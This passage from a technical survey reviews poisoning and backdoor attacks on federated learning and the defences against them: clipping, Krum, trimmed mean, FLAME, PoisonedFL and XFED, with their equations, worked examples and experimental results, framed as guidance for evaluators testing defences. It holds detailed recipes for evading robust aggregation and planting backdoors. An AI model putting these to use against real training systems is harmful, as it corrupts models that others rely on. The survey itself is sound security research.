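The attacker's task is simpler against norm clipping, because a fixed bound doesn't depend on what other clients send. Sun and colleagues described an attack that never exceeds the bound. The malicious client trains on its poisoned data for a while, then moves the model back into a ball of radius $r$ around the global model $w_t$:

$$w \leftarrow w_t + (w - w_t)\cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{r}{\lVert w - w_t\rVert_2}\right)$$

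It repeats these two steps several times, a method called *projected gradient descent*. In the one-parameter example, training moves $w$ up from 0, and each projection returns it to the limit of 0.3, the attacker's best permitted value.

Repeating the projection during training usually works better than shrinking the finished update once, as train-and-scale does. Take a model with two parameters, starting at zero, and the loss

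$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + 100\,(w_2 - 0.1)^2$$

Unrestricted training reaches (1, 0.1). Shrinking this to length 0.3 gives (0.299, 0.030), with a loss of 0.98. Training inside the ball instead reaches about (0.284, 0.098), with a loss of 0.51. Rescaling does worse because it shrinks both parameters by the same factor, even though the second matters most and needs only a small change. Training inside the ball makes almost all of that change and shrinks the first parameter slightly more to stay within the limit.

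### Does clipping suffice?

Sun and colleagues used their attack to argue that clipping works rather well. They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify certain writers' sevens as ones. One malicious client took part in every round and boosted its update thirtyfold to offset the averaging. If the server clips updates to norm $M$, the client has to keep its update's norm within $M/30$ before boosting to avoid being clipped.

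In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Clipping updates at a norm of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. Clipping at 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the clipped result helped. The attack was also weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, or when the attacker tried to change how the model classified sevens from more writers.

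These results were more favourable to clipping than earlier ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) later reported that the effect varies by task. A clipping bound of 10 cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without changing main-task accuracy. With the same bound, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, and adding noise lowered the rate for two of them by only about five percentage points.

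Sun and colleagues called clipping a possible defence against "current backdoor attacks" but noted that their own attack might not be the best one within the bound, especially if the attacker can act in many rounds. With 30 clients and a bound of 3, a malicious client can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round, but over 100 rounds that could add up to 10. Clipping therefore limits the total change only if honest training undoes the attacker's changes between attacks.

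In Sun and colleagues' experiment, honest clients could correct the poisoned model because they were allowed to hold correctly labelled examples of the sevens under attack. *Attack of the Tails* therefore used inputs that honest clients rarely have. Its attacker taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a digit classifier to read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. Neither kind of picture occurs in the standard training data, so honest clients have no examples that would correct the model.

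The attacker took part in one round out of ten and used projected training, sometimes followed by boosting up to the bound. With a carefully chosen radius, both versions inserted the backdoor despite every defence in the comparison, including clipping, clipping with noise, and Krum. Krum even strengthened the attack. An attacker who could only change the training data did worse. Krum rejected these updates because they were too large, but the attacker still got past clipping by inserting the backdoor gradually.

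The attack weakened as honest clients received more of the rare pictures with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. The attacker also had to mix rare and ordinary pictures in its own data, because too few rare ones taught the model little, and the attack was also weak with rare ones alone.

*Attack of the Tails* backs this up with a theorem about how small a backdoor can be. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ to the inputs are enough to make a network misclassify a set of rare examples $D_{\text{edge}}$. Then, under certain conditions, changing one layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$ plants a backdoor for the same examples, with

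$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations. A network that is easy to fool with small input changes would therefore also be easy to backdoor with a short update. But the proof assumes that the activations of all examples, ordinary and rare, are linearly independent. This is possible only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, so the theorem doesn't cover a typical network trained on 50,000 pictures.

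The two papers are compatible because clipping slowed the attacker enough for honest clients to correct the model's behaviour on common inputs, but not on inputs they had never seen. Later experiments are consistent with this explanation. *FTA* (2023) found that clipping updates to the round's average length undermined earlier backdoors on three image datasets. It didn't stop the paper's own attack, which adapts the trigger and needed a much shorter update. Researchers still use clipping to test new attacks. *DOPA* (2025), for example, tests a single malicious client against clipping bounds of 1.0 and 0.1.

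Stricter filtering harms honest people with unusual data. In *Attack of the Tails*, ten honest clients were given correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. Adding noise to the global model stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy on these planes more than on the other pictures.

### Fitting the attack to the rule

For untargeted poisoning there is no trigger to learn, and the attacker simply wants to push the model as far as possible in a bad direction. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote this as an optimisation problem. Let $s_j$ be +1 if honest training would increase parameter $j$ in this round and −1 if it would decrease it. Let $w$ be the global model that the server would compute without an attack, and $w'$ the one it computes with the attack. The attacker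 maximises

$$s^\top (w - w')$$

so that each parameter moves as far as possible in the opposite of its honest direction. How to do this depends on the aggregation rule.

Against Krum, one malicious client submits the model

$$w_t - \lambda s$$

and the others send nearly identical copies, so that its nearest neighbours are close. The attacker wants the largest $\lambda$ for which Krum still selects this model. Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit for $\lambda$, start there, run Krum on the attacker's own computer and halve $\lambda$ until Krum selects the malicious model. An attacker who can't see the honest updates substitutes the models that its own clients trained before the attack.

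Against the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest one. The server discards these values, but it also discards equally many honest values at the other end, which shifts the average of the rest. In the five-client example, the honest values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the malicious client sends 0.5, the server drops 0.5 and 3 and averages 1, 2 and 2 to get 1.67, less than the honest average of 2. The conspicuous −18 gave the same result, so the attacker gains nothing by sending a more extreme value and can stay close to the honest ones. Fang and colleagues use the same values against the median.

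They tested the attacks with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on non-IID data. The server knew the number of malicious clients and set its rules accordingly, which helped the defence. A neural network for MNIST digits had these error rates:

| Rule | No attack | Swapped labels | Attacker sees only its own clients | Attacker sees all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
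| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

Neither swapping labels in the training data nor sending random updates had much effect on Krum or the trimmed mean. An evaluator who tried only these attacks would have thought both rules robust. The trimmed mean's error rate rose from 17% to 69% on tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, though it looks fairly good even in the last column.

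These results don't contradict the proofs that the trimmed mean and the median have the best possible error rate for certain problems. Those proofs describe how the error shrinks as the amount of data grows, but they leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to make a model useless.

### Searching for the largest accepted step

Halving is a crude way to find $\lambda$. If Krum would accept anything up to 1.9 and the attacker starts at 2, it tries 2, then 1, and stops at barely half the possible damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, improved the search and gave the attack a more general form. The malicious update is

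$$\nabla^m = \nabla^b + \gamma \nabla^p$$

where $\nabla^b$ is the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows, $\nabla^p$ is a fixed harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the length of the step. If the attacker knows the rule, it looks for the $\gamma$ that does the most damage under that rule. For Krum, this is the largest value at which Krum still selects the malicious update.

If it doesn't know the rule, it can use the honest updates as a yardstick. In the *min-max* attack, the malicious update's distance to every honest update must be no greater than the largest distance between two honest ones:

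$$\max_i \lVert \nabla^m - \nabla_i \rVert_2 \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \nabla_i - \nabla_j \rVert_2$$

The *min-sum* attack instead adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to the honest ones. This total must not exceed the largest such total for any honest update. Equivalently, the malicious update may lie no further from $\nabla^b$, the average of all honest updates, than the most distant honest update does.

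The five-client example shows how min-max works. The honest updates are (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). Their average is (2, 1.75), and the two furthest apart are at distance 2. The attacker starts at the average and moves a distance $\gamma$ against it, in the direction (−0.753, −0.659), but must stay within 2 of every honest update. It first tries $\gamma = 2$, which puts it too far from (3, 2). It then tries 1, which passes, and 1.5, which fails, and keeps halving its steps until it settles near 1.03. The resulting update is (1.23, 1.07). Its Krum score is 1.51, lower than the best honest update's 1.60, so Krum would select it even though the attacker used no knowledge of Krum. The model would then move by 1.6 in that round, instead of the 2.7 given by the honest average.

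An evaluator has to choose the starting value carefully. The steps of the search, as printed in the paper, shrink so quickly that it can only reach values between half and one and a half times the starting value. Someone who starts it at 10 when the limit is 1 will find no acceptable update and may attribute that failure to the defence.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the attacks on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and an attacker who sees all honest updates, main-task accuracy fell by this many percentage points:

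| Rule (accuracy without attack) | Fang and colleagues | Baruch and colleagues | Min-max | Min-sum | Search with known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (53.5%) | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum (67.6%) | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan (66.9%) | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean (67.7%) | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median (65.5%) | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

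Min-sum did more damage than Fang and colleagues' attack under every aggregation rule, although only their attack was designed with knowledge of the rule. Knowing the defence didn't make up for poor optimisation. It did make well-optimised attacks stronger, most of all against Krum, where the version tailored to the rule reduced the model to random guessing.

An attack that follows a fixed recipe can even improve the model it targets. On a dataset of shopping records, Baruch and colleagues' attack raised the accuracy of a model trained with Krum by 15.8 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small shifts acted as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting noise. The tailored attack cut the same model's accuracy from 62.1% to below 1%.

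The direction $\nabla^p$ matters as much as the length. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried moving against the average update, against its signs alone, and against the standard deviations of the parameters. With Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, using the standard deviations lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, and the other two directions lowered it by about 15 points each. With Krum on MNIST, moving against the average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while moving against the signs lowered it by 24.1 points. The attacker can choose a direction by simulating training with its own clients' data, since the direction that worked best in simulation also worked best in the real system.

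None of the three directions is necessarily the most damaging, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) object in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*. They have the attacker train a bad model instead. The attacker predicts the next global model from past ones, changes that prediction until it classifies badly, and then projects the update into a ball whose radius it sets from its own clients' honest updates. This attack did more damage than six earlier ones. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises attacks such as Fang and colleagues' for maximising the damage in each round separately instead of coordinating it across rounds.

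Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also built a defence, divide-and-conquer, that takes account of direction, which the distance tests ignore. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest along it. Many identical malicious updates help to create such a direction. They then attacked their own defence, choosing $\gamma$ so that as many malicious updates as possible would survive the filter. This adaptive attack was the most damaging on all the IID datasets, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 6.1 points.

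That is good evidence, but only about attacks that take a single step along one of three directions. On non-IID handwriting data, the defence failed when the attacker could see the honest updates. The min-sum attack reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% because the honest updates already pointed in many different directions. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, accuracy fell by at most 12.7 points.

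### Penalty, projection or search

These attacks restrict distance by adding a penalty to the loss, projecting the model back into a permitted region, or searching for the longest accepted step along a chosen direction. An evaluator should choose among these methods based on the defence's decision rule and the attacker's goal.

Projection is the strongest of the three against norm clipping because the evaluator knows the bound, the permitted region is a ball and, unlike with a penalty, all the training effort goes into the backdoor. Krum has no fixed permitted region, because whether it selects an update depends on the other updates in the round. The evaluator would have to estimate a radius, and an estimate that is too small makes the attack look weaker than it is.

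A penalty suits defences that rank updates, since every reduction in the score improves the attacker's chances. It also works for measures like the angle to the global model, where projection may be awkward. Its weakness is still the choice of $\alpha$. The two methods combine well, as in Baruch and colleagues' backdoor, where the penalty guides training and a final clamp keeps every parameter within its range.

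To search along a fixed direction, an attacker only needs to know whether a simulated copy of the defence accepts each update. The search therefore works on rules like Krum that sort and select, for which the attacker can't compute useful gradients. It is the natural test for untargeted poisoning, but a poor one for backdoors unless the direction comes from a model already trained on the trigger. Even then, it amounts to train-and-scale, which misses anything the attacker could gain by changing direction within the allowed distance.

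Poisoned updates sometimes do more damage when they are far from honest ones. Fang and colleagues had proposed a defence that computes a robust aggregate with and without each update and discards the updates whose inclusion does the most harm. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated it with enormous updates. The robust rule ignores an enormous update in both calculations, so the update appears harmless and scores about as well as an honest one. Some of these updates then survive the selection and wreck the model. With the trimmed mean as the robust rule, this attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 56.3 points, compared with 42.9 for min-max. An evaluation that tested only close updates would have missed the more damaging attack.

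### Proving that an update is short

Secure aggregation rules out Krum and the median, but the server could still enforce a norm bound using the range proofs that Sun and colleagues suggested. A client could then no longer multiply its update by 100 and hide it in the sum, so simple model replacement would fail.

A proof of length would not stop projected training, because the attacker's update really is within the bound and its proof is valid. The proof doesn't show whether the client trained on real data or which direction the update takes, and it doesn't limit how many clients one person controls. Cryptography can force every attacker to keep to the bound, but the projected attacker already does, so the protection can be no better than that of ordinary clipping at the same bound.

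It may be somewhat worse, because the server has to choose the bound without seeing the lengths of individual updates. *FTA* notes that the lengths of honest updates fluctuate when training starts from scratch, and its server recalculates the bound from the individual updates in each round. Under secure aggregation, the server would need another protocol to learn those lengths or would have to fix a bound in advance. A bound loose enough for the early rounds, when honest updates are long, lets the attacker send longer updates than honest participants do in later rounds, when honest updates are short.

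## From 2022: how many participants the attacker controls, and how little it needs to know

The untargeted attacks of 2019 to 2021 mostly assumed that the adversary controlled about a fifth of the clients, and some also let it see every honest update. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* that no attacker could gain that much control or access in a system that companies actually run. The paper appeared at a major security conference in 2022, and researchers still argue about it. Two of its four authors had designed the min-max attack, and the other two worked at Google.

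### The case for small numbers

Leading attack papers let the adversary control up to 25% of clients, and defence papers went up to 50%. On Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Most of these papers simulated 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. A real phone fleet has between a thousand and ten billion clients, and the server samples a small fraction of them each round.

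Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered what such an attack would cost. The adversary could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or get malicious code into a popular app. The adversary would then have to evade malware scans and pay engineers to adapt the attack whenever the app's training code changed. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of participants, but would probably control the server too, and then no aggregation rule would help.

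"Back to the Drawing Board" sorts untargeted attacks by whether the adversary changes updates or only data, whether it sees the global model, and whether it keeps adapting during training. The paper considers two of the eight combinations realistic. In one, the adversary tampers with clients' data once, before training, and never sees the model. This requires no access to the app's internals, so the adversary might reach 0.1% of clients. In the other, it breaks into the devices, sees the global model whenever the server picks one of them, and sends any update it likes. That is much harder, so the paper sets the limit at 0.01% of clients. It rules out the other six combinations; for example, an adversary that can't see the model has nothing to adapt to.

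Both percentages come from surveys and a discussion among experts at a Google workshop, so they are informed guesses rather than measurements.

### What random sampling does

Suppose a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server samples $n$ clients each round. A round then has $pn$ malicious clients on average, and none with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 0.1% of clients malicious and 1,000 sampled, the average is one malicious client per round. Since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, about 37% of rounds have none, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more.

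| Malicious share | Clients per round | Expected malicious clients | Rounds with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 0.001% |

Sampling leaves gaps between the adversary's appearances but doesn't reduce its average share of the updates. How much the gaps help the defence depends on the aggregation rule. Under plain averaging, one boosted update can replace the whole model, so a single appearance is enough. Under norm clipping with bound $M$, one malicious client among 1,000 can move the model by at most $M/1000$ in a round, whereas 200 could move it by $M/5$. Honest clients can also undo some of the damage in the rounds between appearances.

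A small sample can lack an honest majority even when most clients are honest. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, at least half the sample is malicious in 3.3% of rounds. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor defence, assumes an honest majority in every sample, which would be false in those rounds.

### How little damage realistic attackers did

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their limits on three datasets, including FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that they divided among 34,000 simulated clients. They also built a stronger attack, in which the adversary trains the global model to get worse on clean data, scales the resulting update to the length of a typical honest one, and searches for the multiple of that update that does the most damage under the server's rule.

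At the realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients malicious, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. The strongest attacks were also run for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under clipping fell by less than 5%. Clipping also needs far less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates and so makes 12.5 million comparisons with 5,000 clients in a round.

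The paper also found that a model trained with plain averaging still reached high accuracy, but the figure it reports is the best accuracy from any round. Against averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a constant such as $10^{20}$, which destroys the model the first time the server picks a malicious client. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round, 500 rounds and 0.01% of clients malicious, this would happen in 92% of runs, so most runs would end with a useless model. The result holds for an operator who tests every version and keeps the best, but not for one who deploys the model from the last round. The size of the drop in accuracy is also unclear, because the paper's introduction gives ten points for this experiment and its results section gives about two.

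The findings also cover only untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a defended system just by changing labels. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a 50% attack success rate against plain averaging with eight malicious clients among 80,000, or 0.01% of the total.

### The case for testing with more

A defence that withstands the best possible attack from a strong attacker also withstands weaker attackers. This holds for the number of clients controlled as well as for knowledge, since an attacker with 20% of the clients can always tell most of them to behave honestly. But experiments use fixed attacks, so surviving one at a high share doesn't guarantee surviving it at a lower one. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%. FoolsGold, a defence that treats clients with similar updates as attackers,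 did badly against few malicious clients, better against more, and worse again at the highest shares. Testing only one share in the middle could have missed both weaknesses.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that filters which always split the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one will throw away honest updates in a round without an attack. If malicious clients are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues believe, most rounds may have no attack. A defence that fails when 20% of clients are malicious may also still be good enough at 0.1%. Evaluators should therefore test low shares of malicious clients as well as high ones.

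Fake clients are a more direct challenge to the small numbers. An attacker need not break into anyone's phone if it can run many copies of the app in emulators on its own computer. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the costs, assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app and real data. They also tried a mixture, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the fake clients synthetic pictures. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 real clients, 20% of all clients malicious, and the median as the aggregation rule:

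| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 249 fake, 1 compromised | $250 | 13.3% |
| 244 fake, 5 compromised | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

One compromised client was nearly as useful to the attacker as 200, although its data included only one picture of an airplane and none from three of the ten classes. But the prices are low because the population is small. To make up 20% of a fleet with a billion honest clients, the attacker would need 250 million fake ones, which would cost $250 million at the same price per client.

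The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and Houmansadr co-wrote both. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that attackers can't inject fake clients on a large scale into systems like Google's keyboard, but think apps built on third-party software may be vulnerable. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator keeps fake accounts out, and argue that an operator who can't do this should solve that problem before deploying federated learning.

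The argument from large numbers doesn't apply to a federation of ten hospitals or banks. Researchers call this *cross-silo* learning, as opposed to *cross-device* learning on phones. All members take part in every round, so a single dishonest member can attack every time and makes up 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems, so attackers are unlikely to break in and stay for the whole of training. This is a good argument about outside attackers, but it is weaker when a member decides to cheat. They also tested a milder threat, in which some of the organisations' customers supply poisoned data, and found that it had no effect even under plain averaging.

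### PoisonedFL: one direction for the whole of training

An attacker with only fake clients has no honest data or updates to imitate. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) showed that an attack can work without them. Its attack, PoisonedFL, uses only the global models the server sends out, without knowing which defence is in place.

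They started from a weakness in earlier attacks, which work out a new harmful direction in every round. On MNIST, with the trimmed mean as the defence, Fang and colleagues' attack at first reversed the sign of only about 10% of the parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later the attack reversed more than 40%, largely undoing its earlier changes, and the model recovered.

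PoisonedFL avoids this by fixing the direction in advance. The attacker tosses a coin for each parameter and records the results as a list $s$ of +1s and −1s, which it keeps for the whole of training. The direction can be random because a large enough move in a random direction ruins the model. In round $t$, every fake client sends

$$\lambda_t\, v_t \odot s$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, $v_t$ is a vector of length 1 that gives the relative size of each entry, and $\lambda_t$ sets the overall length. To make the sizes look plausible, the attacker takes the latest change in the global model, subtracts its own last update scaled to the same length, and uses the sizes of what remains as an estimate of the honest clients'. It sets $\lambda_t$ to a factor $c$ times the length of the latest change in the model.

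The factor $c$ starts at 8, which may be too conspicuous for some defences. The attacker therefore checks whether its updates are getting through. It looks at how the global model has changed over the last 50 rounds and counts the parameters that moved in the direction given by $s$. If the server filtered out every malicious update, each parameter matches with probability one half. With 10,000 parameters, the attacker would then expect 5,000 matches, with a standard deviation of

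$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50$$

If the attacker counts 5,200 matches, that is four standard deviations above chance, which would happen by luck about three times in 100,000. The attacker therefore concludes that the attack is working and leaves $c$ unchanged. Xie and colleagues require this probability to be at most 1%, which takes about 5,117 matches. With fewer matches, the attacker multiplies $c$ by 0.7 and continues. Seven failures reduce $c$ to 0.66, close to the minimum of 0.5.

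The test becomes more sensitive as the model grows. With a million parameters, a match rate of 50.12% is enough. The test works even though a network's parameters depend on each other, because the randomness comes from the attacker's own coin tosses. A defender can't easily withhold this feedback, since clients need the global model to train. Backdoor attackers can use the same idea. In Hu and colleagues' 3DFed attack, the attacker plants a marker in its update and looks for it in the next global model to decide how aggressively to attack.

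Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, with 10% of them taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from 34.8% to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The best earlier attack reached 45%, even though its attacker knew the aggregation rule and saw every honest update. With 60 fake clients, PoisonedFL still broke every defence the team tried except Multi-Krum and FLAME, which clusters the updates to find outliers.

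### XFED: malicious clients that never communicate

In most attacks, the malicious clients agree on one poisoned update in each round, which means traffic between them that a firewall might detect. Mouri and colleagues removed this requirement. They imagine malware that spreads through an infected app and then works alone on each phone. In the stronger version of XFED, each copy trains an honest local model $\phi$ and sends

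$$\phi - \mu\, \frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert_2}$$

In the paper's definition, $\phi$ is the client's whole model, not just the change from the global one, so the attack pulls every parameter towards zero. All clients start the round from the same global model and end up with similar $\phi$, so they pull in nearly the same direction. That direction also changes little from one round to the next. This probably explains why the clients don't need to communicate.

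To choose $\mu$, each client calculates a value for every parameter of the global model. This value is the parameter's median change over past rounds plus four times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Suppose a parameter changed by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 units. The median is 2, the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 8, and their median is 1. The result is 2 + 4 × 1 = 6, and it would be the same if the largest change were 100 instead of 10. $\mu$ is the length of the vector containing the values for all parameters. Clients that have received the same global models compute the same $\mu$, so the server unintentionally coordinates them.

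Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL, with very different results from those of Xie and colleagues. The table gives the loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in percentage points:

| Rule | PoisonedFL (Xie and colleagues) | PoisonedFL (Mouri and colleagues) | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 62.5 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Median | 67.1 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 70.0 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| FLTrust | 71.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

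In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset and gives more weight to clients' updates that resemble it. Mouri and colleagues recommend it as the most reliable defence, whereas Xie and colleagues report breaking it. The number of rounds may explain much of the difference. Mouri and colleagues trained for 250 rounds with 40 clients and IID data, but Xie and colleagues' MNIST experiment ran for well over 2,000 rounds. A short experiment disadvantages an attack that builds up slowly and needs 50 rounds for each check of its progress. The networks and data distributions also differed, so this explanation remains a guess until somebody varies only the number of rounds.

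XFED was much stronger against FLAME, where it lowered accuracy by 67.5 points on the same dataset. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, 500 of which took part in each round, it also did more damage than other attacks under nearly every defence except FLTrust.

Mouri and colleagues dispute Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that averaging is enough to protect real systems. Their experiments don't settle this, because the smallest malicious share they tried was 1%, 10 to 100 times the disputed limits. An attacker who uses XFED doesn't need a command server but still has to infect a large share of the phones with malware, which was the original main objection.

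### Attacks and defences that span rounds

Small shifts in a constant direction, like those of Baruch and colleagues, look harmless in any one round, so an evaluator who tests rounds separately will miss the damage.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds is vulnerable to such attacks, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. For any such rule, there is a simple (strongly convex) problem on which the error stays at least of the order of

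$$\frac{\delta \sigma^2}{\kappa}$$

however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients, and $\kappa$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves.

Their remedy is *worker momentum*. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\, g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds. The honest clients' random errors mostly cancel, but a malicious shift that always points the same way does not. Averaging over 100 rounds cuts the honest noise to a tenth, so a shift of half a standard deviation in each round becomes five standard deviations, which a robust rule can detect. Malicious clients can still send whatever they like, but there is much less noise to conceal it.

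Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with *centred clipping*, which limits how far each client's vector can be from the previous round's result. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 25 clients, five of which used Baruch and colleagues' attack, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained without an attack. Momentum generally also helped the other rules.

The guarantee assumes IID data and the same malicious clients throughout. If the malicious clients can change from round to round, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance so that nobody can pose as somebody else. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) illustrates the danger with three clients who take turns being malicious. Training with momentum drifted away from the best solution, and further as the attack got stronger.

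With a fleet of phones, the server lacks the necessary history of each client's updates. If it samples 1,000 of a million clients each round, it sees each client once every thousand rounds on average, so a running average of a client's updates would consist mostly of updates to outdated versions of the model.

Even with a full history, the server has to look for the right pattern. FLDetector flags clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones, on the theory that attackers are more erratic than honest clients. PoisonedFL's updates are very consistent, and it raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 to 90% under this defence too. Xie and colleagues then tried removing clients whose updates changed sign too rarely. This caught the original attack, but not a version in which each fake client reversed about 8% of its signs at random. They also tried searching for identical updates, but this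 stopped working once each fake client added enough noise of its own. Xie and colleagues designed both the attack and these two filters, so a determined defender might do better.

Malicious clients can also send honest updates for a while to earn trust. Zhang and colleagues designed EnCAgg to defend against clients that decide each round whether to attack. The server compares all updates with those of at least two clients known to be honest. This requirement is easier to meet among hospitals than among anonymous phones.

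### What an evaluator may assume in each setting

If an operator verifies the devices in a large phone fleet, an evaluator may assume that at most about 0.1% of clients are malicious and that the server samples clients at random. The evaluator then needs to simulate thousands of clients over thousands of rounds, and should report the accuracy of both the final model and the best one. The evaluation should still include backdoors, since they have succeeded with only 0.01% of clients malicious.

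Where anybody can install the app and the operator doesn't check devices, the share of malicious clients depends on the attacker's budget and the size of the population. Controlling 20% of the clients is cheap when a young app has only 1,000 users. The evaluator should use attacks such as PoisonedFL that work without honest data, and shouldn't rely on clients' histories, because an attacker can replace a fake client the server distrusts with a new one.

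In a federation of organisations, the evaluator can start with one dishonest member and then try two. With ten members, these are shares of 10% and 20%, which would be unrealistically high for a fleet of phones. The dishonest member has real data and takes part in every round. But the server knows who each member is, so the evaluator may let the defence use momentum and other records of past behaviour. Depending on how members send their updates, the dishonest member may see the others' before sending its own, as a full-information adversary does.

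## 2022 to 2024: passing several detection tests at once

A server that tests only one property of an update, such as its length, will accept a poisoned update that is abnormal only in another, such as its direction. From 2022, designers of defences therefore combined several tests. They expected that adjusting an update to pass one test would make it fail another, so an attacker could pass them all only by giving up the backdoor. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, call this the adversarial dilemma.

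The attacker needs a model that contains a working backdoor and passes every test. If no such model exists, the attacker must choose between passing every test and keeping the backdoor working. But an attack can also fail because the attacker's training method didn't find a model that does exist, so a failed attack is weak evidence that none exists unless the method was good at finding such models.

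### FLAME: angle, length and noise

FLAME, a backdoor defence from 2022, combines a filter with two ways of limiting whatever gets past it. As Krauß and colleagues describe it, the server takes four steps:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of clients' models, using the cosine distance.
2. It groups the models with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and keeps only the majority cluster.
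3. It clips the remaining updates to their median length.
4. It averages them and adds random noise to the result.

An attacker can adjust an update's angle to pass the angle test, but the update is still clipped, and the noise should mask a backdoor small enough to survive both steps. The noise also lowers main-task accuracy when nobody is attacking.

The filter works only if the honest models form the tightest group. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested plain HDBSCAN clustering with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. Their reported error rates imply that it kept all nine malicious updates and only two of the eleven honest ones. The malicious clients all trained on the same trigger, which probably made their updates resemble each other. The attack success rate was 79% with FLAME and 43% with plain averaging, which included all the honest updates.

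### Multi-Metrics: three distances in one score

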